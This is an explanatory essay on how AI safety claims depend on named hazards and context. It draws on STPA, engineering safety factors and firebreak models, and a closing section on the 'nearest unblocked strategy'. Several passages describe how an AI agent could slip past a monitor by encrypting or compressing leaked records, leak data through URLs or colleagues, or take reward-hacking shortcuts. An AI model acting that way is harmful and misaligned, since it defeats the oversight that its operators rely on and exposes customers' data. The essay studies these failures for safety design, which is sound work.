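If a safety case depends on its list of dangers, developers need a method for making the list. In 2025 the researcher Simon Mylius applied STPA, which looks for harmful commands as well as broken parts, to a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent internally and fears that it will smuggle out confidential data. Mylius examined the commands that pass between the people, the monitoring software and the agent, listed the unsafe ones, and traced the causes of some. He concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check capability thresholds and tests.

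The table applies the same questions to one command, the order that pauses an agent, in a system like the one OpenAI describes:

| How the pause could go wrong | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor doesn't order it | The agent's written reasoning leaves out what it is about to do | Data leave the company |
| The monitor orders it needlessly | A long but legitimate repair looks like an attack | A defender's work stops |
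| It comes too late | The alarm waits for an engineer who is asleep | The data have already gone |
| It ends too soon | A user approves the next step without reading it | The agent carries on |

A better model would help with the hazard in the first row but not with the engineer being asleep. Capability tests don't reveal that problem either, because they test the model and don't cover the staff rota.

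Mylius analysed a hypothetical company, so his study doesn't show whether STPA would have predicted a real accident. A fair test would be to give analysts the design of a test environment as it was before one of the 2026 break-ins and see whether they find the way out.

### Two claims in place of one

Suppose a company wants to say that its chatbot is safe, and has weapons and suicide in mind. It could make this claim about the first:

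**The chatbot, with its biology classifiers, is safe for the public against a person with basic scientific training who wants its help to make a known biological weapon, when that person uses the ordinary public service, with no more than one in 1,000 skilled attempts to get past the safeguards producing useful help.**

And this one about the second:

**The chatbot, with its crisis features, is safe for users who are thinking of suicide against replies that encourage self-harm or discourage them from seeking help, in conversations of any length up to six months, with no more than one conversation in 10,000 containing such a reply.**

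The levels are invented, and the company would have to defend them. The claims require quite different evidence:

| | Weapon claim | Suicide claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Biologists and people skilled at jailbreaks | Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis |
| What they test | Determined attempts to defeat the classifiers | Long, realistic conversations with no attempt to trick the model |
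| What counts as failure | Useful help towards a weapon | A harmful reply, or silence when the user needs help |
| What to watch after release | New jailbreaks and stolen accounts | Complaints, deaths and samples of real conversations, with privacy protected |

The company could easily neglect the fourth row for the second claim, because a person harmed by the chatbot may never report it. The third row also reveals a gap in the claim's wording, which covers only harmful replies. A chatbot that stopped replying whenever somebody mentioned suicide would satisfy it. The company should add that the chatbot must offer a way to reach human help.

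The company would need some 30,000 test conversations without a failure to support a limit of one failure in 10,000 with about 95% confidence, since (9,999/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Even this limit would allow 120 harmful conversations a week if 1.2 million people a week had one such conversation each.

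## Can a system be safe without naming a hazard?

A company that has to write separate safety claims about weapons and suicide may wonder why it can't simply build a safe chatbot. One claim would be enough if safety were a property of a chatbot as weight is a property of a brick. There are serious reasons to think safety is sometimes like this: engineers call it a property of systems, people compare products by their total number of deaths, and lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks.

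### Parts, systems and settings

People who call safety a property may think that it belongs to:

- a single component, such as a valve or a tube
- a whole system, such as a hospital with its equipment, staff and procedures
- a system together with a hazard and a setting

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known defender of the idea that safety belongs to systems. In *Engineering a Safer World*, her book on accident prevention, she calls safety "a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). She argues against engineers who try to prevent accidents by making each part more reliable.

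Leveson gives an example from hospitals in *Safety-III*, where separate tubes deliver medicine, oxygen and food. If all the tubes have the same connectors, a nurse can attach one to the wrong line. Each tube works perfectly, so nobody would find the danger by inspecting them one at a time. Designers can remove the danger by giving each type of tube a connector that fits only the right line. Leveson calls safety *emergent* because it arises from the way the parts interact.

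This rules out safety as a property of components, but safety can still depend on the setting. Leveson imagines someone firing a gun, pointed away from themselves, in a desert with nobody around for hundreds of miles. That is safe, but doing the same in a crowded mall is not, although the gun is just as reliable there. She concludes, "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not." The second half is too strong, since sand can jam a gun that works well in a mall. The first half agrees with the five-part claim. She also told Control, a magazine for industrial engineers, that safety emerges when components interact "within a larger context".

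Even if we count the mall and its shoppers as part of the system, so that safety can be a property of the system, someone still has to name the harm. Even in the empty desert, the shot could damage the shooter's hearing. Leveson's own definition requires naming the harm, because it defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable.

### Is safety a property of an AI model?

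Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that questions about AI safety are meaningful only in a specified context. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may simply mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

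Disinformation raises the same difficulty. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarize true news stories, and a propagandist could then present them misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also expect companies to detect misuse more easily from an account's whole history than from individual requests.

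Their example about biological weapons is more dated. They wrote that the relevant information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part, but developers now treat some models as able to help, based on the developers' own thresholds. That changes the size of the risk, but a model still can't tell from a question about viruses whether the person asking works on vaccines.

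Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person in the image consented. A developer may still decide to block all nude images, since refusing those has much smaller drawbacks than refusing all emails.

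In the remaining exceptions, the safety claim does not depend on the setting. If a model can never produce sexual images of children, it is safe against that hazard wherever people use it. But the claim still covers only the named hazard, so it gives no assurance about others, such as phishing.

O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that people can sometimes improve safety by intervening directly on the model. This is true, but where best to intervene is a separate question from what safety is. A manufacturer can make fever syrup safer by changing the cap, but its safety still depends on who tries to open the bottle.

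Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) offer more support for working on the model itself. They distinguish *alignment*, which often depends on context and people's preferences, from *capability control*, which sets hard limits on what a model may do, even when someone tries to get around them. A model that has never learned how to make a nerve agent can't explain it to anyone unless a user supplies the missing knowledge. This is about as close as a model can come to being safe by itself, but somebody still has to decide which abilities to restrict, and each restriction addresses a particular danger.

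David Manheim, an AI safety researcher, argues that tests can't establish a language model's safety without a standard for what it must and must not do and where people may use it, and that a model released without such a standard is unsafe. He compares this with engineering, where a manufacturer can rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and range of temperatures, and a tester can then check whether the rod meets the rating. Language models have no comparable specification.

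A critic replied with Manheim's own example, imagining the same rod in the same car in two worlds, where engineers have written a safety standard for the rod in only one. The critic argued that the car is equally safe in both worlds, but that using the rod without a standard would still be foolish.

The objection is correct, because a standard changes what people have reason to believe about the rod but doesn't change the rod. The toy with poisonous paint was likewise dangerous before anyone could have known. But the objection doesn't show that safety is a property of the rod, as its strength is, because whether the rod is strong enough depends on the car. A rod that can bear 10 kilonewtons is safe in a car that puts 5 on it and dangerous in a car that puts 12 on it.

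McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, connect the two sides of this debate. They call work on a general model's abilities *upstream* safety and work on a product where it is used *downstream* safety. Their downstream example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

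Carmakers sometimes assess a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Despite the name, this fits the relational view, because the engineers replace a known context with a list of possible ones. McDermid and colleagues describe their experience with a flat electric motor. A carmaker might put one at each wheel, combine one on the rear axle with one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. The engineers had to consider all these uses, which was more complex than analysing one actual car. The list for a general-purpose language model would be far longer.

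McDermid and colleagues propose dividing a safety case into modules, with separate arguments for the general model, for a version trained for one purpose, and for the whole system around it. Researchers upstream may find that a model performs worse when conditions differ from its training. Engineers downstream must then find out whether a car trained on French roads would misread German signs. Jailbreaks that succeed tens of percent of the time look terrible to engineers who aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours, but how much they matter depends on what the model is doing.

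### Two designs with the same death toll

Buyers often need to know which of two products is safer overall, and they can't learn that from a list of separate claims. Suppose two home heater designs can each kill people by starting a fire or leaking carbon monoxide. The table gives invented death rates per million user-years, where a user-year is one person using the heater for one year.

| Conditions | Design A: fire + gas | Design B: fire + gas |
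|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 2 + 9 = 11 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Twice the exposure to fire | 4 + 9 = 13 | 16 + 3 = 19 |
| Twice the exposure to gas | 2 + 18 = 20 | 8 + 6 = 14 |

In ordinary use the designs are equally deadly. Design A is safer for families who keep the heater near curtains, and design B is safer for families who seal their windows in winter. If exposure to fire is x times the ordinary level and exposure to gas is y times, design A is safer when

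**2x + 9y < 8x + 3y, or y < x**

A single ranking therefore depends on assumptions about how much people encounter each hazard and how much each kind of death matters. If a regulator counts each death from gas as two, because people can't see or smell the gas, the weighted totals are 20 and 14, the same as when exposure doubles.

Adding the rates assumes that neither hazard changes the other. If sleepers poisoned by gas can't escape a fire, a combined accident may kill more people than the separate rates suggest. The total also leaves out any hazard that nobody counted. If design A gives off fumes that cause four cancers, it was less safe than design B all along. And a total doesn't show who dies. Some air bags saved adults while killing children, which the total number of deaths didn't show.

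Some rankings need fewer assumptions. A design C with one death from fire and two from gas would rank above both A and B for any mix of exposures and whatever weight a regulator gave each kind of death. We could reasonably call C safer without describing the users, but only with respect to fire and gas.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that organizations should be compared by their accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. They criticize scholars who treat aircraft carriers as models of reliable operation, because landing on a carrier has a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. Those scholars also studied carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather. In war, the need to launch aircraft quickly may come before the crew's safety.

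An overall comparison is thus a legitimate safety claim about a broad hazard, such as death from any cause on a list. It must still specify the users, conditions and period. A claim can also name the harm without naming everything that might cause it, as "death from any cause" does.

### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Engineers often protect people from causes that nobody has identified. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, begins with the question "safe against what?" and observes that people hold bridge designers responsible for a collapse, but traditionally not for someone who jumps off or throws things at passing ships. He then argues that safe design also has to deal with *uncertainty*, where the probabilities, and sometimes even the possible outcomes, are unknown. Several common practices help with this:

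- *Inherently safe design* removes a source of danger instead of containing it, for example by using fireproof materials in place of flammable ones.
- A *safety factor* adds spare strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the heaviest load that engineers expect.
- *Independent barriers* back one another up. Sweden's plan for nuclear waste puts it in copper canisters, surrounds them with clay and buries them deep in rock. If the copper fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay and rock may still contain the waste.

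According to Hansson, safety factors in standard accounts compensate for heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, errors in the theory, human mistakes and possibly unknown ways of failing. Engineers can estimate some of these from experience, but they can't easily calculate the chance that their own calculation is wrong.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they could be expected to save, money that would save far more people if spent elsewhere. He thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and the result would then be disastrous.

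A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much this doubt can matter. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking. The overall probability is

**0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵**

or about 10,000 times the original estimate. If the lifeboats would work equally well in either case, the cost per life saved falls from $1,000 million to about $100,000. Hansson would probably object to the 1 in 1,000, since he doubts that anyone can give such mistakes a meaningful probability. But the lifeboats would be worth considering even if the chance of a mistake were much smaller.

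A designer can protect people in an accident without listing every possible cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink a ship. But the shipbuilders do have to foresee that passengers may need to leave the ship. Lifeboats won't help passengers who are trapped below deck by a fire or who have food poisoning.

Safety factors have a similar limit. Hansson explains that engineers typically choose each factor for a particular type of failure, so a part may need one factor against permanent bending and another against *fatigue*, the slow cracking that repeated loads cause. Extra strength can save a bridge from an overloaded lorry, a bad batch of steel or a calculation error, but it doesn't protect a person who jumps off the bridge.

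Adding protection can also cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues report that engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature. They consider it more effective to remove hazards and simplify designs than to add more safety devices. But a substitute can introduce a new hazard, as chlorofluorocarbons did when they replaced poisonous and flammable refrigerants.

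### Firebreaks for the wrong sparks

Designers who save money on spare strength by preparing only for the hazards they expect may create new weaknesses. Carlson and Doyle study this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), using a simplified forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each square has a tree or is empty. A spark lands on a random square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after the fire, on average.

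In Carlson and Doyle's model forest, sparks are much more likely in one corner of the grid. Their program starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, each where it most improves the expected result. The finished forest has small patches of trees in the dangerous corner and large ones elsewhere, separated by firebreaks of empty squares. After an average fire, more than 90% of the grid still has trees, far more than with a random arrangement. But the forest is very sensitive to changes in where the sparks fall, and a single tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through.

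A smaller example shows why. A forest has a western and an eastern half of 50 hectares each, and a spark has a 90% chance of landing in the west. The forester can afford to divide the forest into eight patches. The best plan for these odds is six equal patches in the west and two in the east:

| Plan | Average loss, sparks mostly in the west | Average loss, sparks mostly in the east | Largest possible fire |
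|---|---|---|---|
| Six patches west, two east | 10 hectares | 23.3 hectares | 25 hectares |
| Four patches in each half | 12.5 hectares | 12.5 hectares | 12.5 hectares |

The forester gains 2.5 hectares on average while the forecast is right, but loses almost 11 hectares more than under the even plan if the odds reverse.

Carlson and Doyle say their model does not realistically represent any specific system, although they see the same pattern in computer networks, power grids and living things. The model shows how efficient design can create fragility, but not how often it does.

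Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, showed that the frequency of huge fires in the model depends on the designer's goal. Carlson and Doyle's forester cares only about the average harvest. Newman and colleagues gave extra weight to large losses, which made disasters much rarer and reduced the average yield only slightly. On a 128 by 128 grid, the yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion to large losses. They note that the reduction could be larger in other models. They also conjectured that their forests would cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and unexpected sparks, and the even plan in the table behaves as they expected.

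These results support Hansson's advice to keep a reserve. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly accept less than the maximum yield to gain robustness. But even the cautious forester has prepared only for fire. Firebreaks that contain a fire wherever it starts don't stop beetles that fly from patch to patch.

### Systems that search for another route

A system that searches for ways to reach a goal may find gaps in a list of prohibitions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As its abilities grow, it finds the option of giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any plan in which the AI itself gives people heroin.

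The table adds invented scores to show what happens next. The system chooses the option with the highest score.

| Option | Original score | After a penalty for heroin | After penalties for every listed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 95 | −5 | −5 |
| Give people cocaine | 93 | 93 | −7 |
| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Tell jokes | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each penalty removes one option but not the reason that option scored highly, so the system moves to the most similar option still available. In Arbital's story, the programmers next forbid the system from giving people any drug by force, building machines that do so, or paying others to do it. The system then plans an advertising campaign for heroin. After they forbid that too, it seems to behave well, until it becomes too capable for them to correct and finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

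Arbital gives three conditions for the problem: the system selects actions by their results or conducts some similar search, the range of possible actions is too large for anyone to check, and the programmers lack an exact definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. People can behave similarly, as when a company responds to a ban by adopting the closest practice that is still legal.

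A commenter on Arbital's page objected that sensible researchers wouldn't build such a system, since maximizing a goal with a few penalties attached looks "totally doomed", and would look for designs that don't maximize an explicit goal. This is a fair criticism of the story as a forecast, because today's language models learn from text, examples and ratings, and nobody gives them a formula for happiness. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. In OpenAI's hacking exercises, one model often went for tempting shortcuts and a later one never did, so the behaviour is a concern for some models but not inevitable in every capable one.

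A better requirement forbids the loss instead of each route to it. Suppose a company fears that an AI agent will leak customer records. It could forbid the agent from emailing them, uploading them or copying them to a memory stick, but the agent might still put a record into the address of a web page it requests. The rule "no customer record may reach anyone outside the company" covers that route and every other. The robotaxi rule that a car must not move with somebody underneath works the same way.

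This reply is right about what to write down, but the company also has to enforce the rule. Its monitoring software can't observe the loss directly, so it might search outgoing traffic for customers' names. If the agent compresses or encrypts the file, the software can't find the names and the file gets through. Training the agent against the monitor could make this more likely, since hiding the names earns as good a score as keeping the records inside. The company may also discover a leak only when it is too late to recover the records. To prevent a leak, the company has to block earlier steps, which requires knowing some of the routes.

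Many losses are also harder to define than a leaked record. Arbital points out that people use a single word, "poisonous", for an extremely complicated set of molecules. A rule against making people worse off would require a definition of "worse off" that holds up in situations nobody has imagined. If the programmers measured welfare by how happy people appeared, a system could satisfy the rule by altering people's brains.

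The company also has to think of the loss beforehand. An agent that never leaks a record might still delete all of them. The company can forbid deletion too, but its list of losses can still be incomplete, even though it will be much shorter than a list of routes.

Arbital therefore recommends permitting only approved kinds of action instead of permitting everything except known dangers. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an extreme case, a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model inside it is. The post attributes this safety to the system and not to the model, which fits Leveson's thesis. Limiting the outputs is excellent protection against an AI that takes over other computers, but it would do little to protect patients in a hospital kitchen that relied on the answers to keep hot dogs away from those who might choke.

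Most customers also want an agent that can do more than choose between two answers, and each new permission gives it more ways to leak the records. For example, if the company lets its agent write to colleagues, the agent can ask one of them to send the records out.
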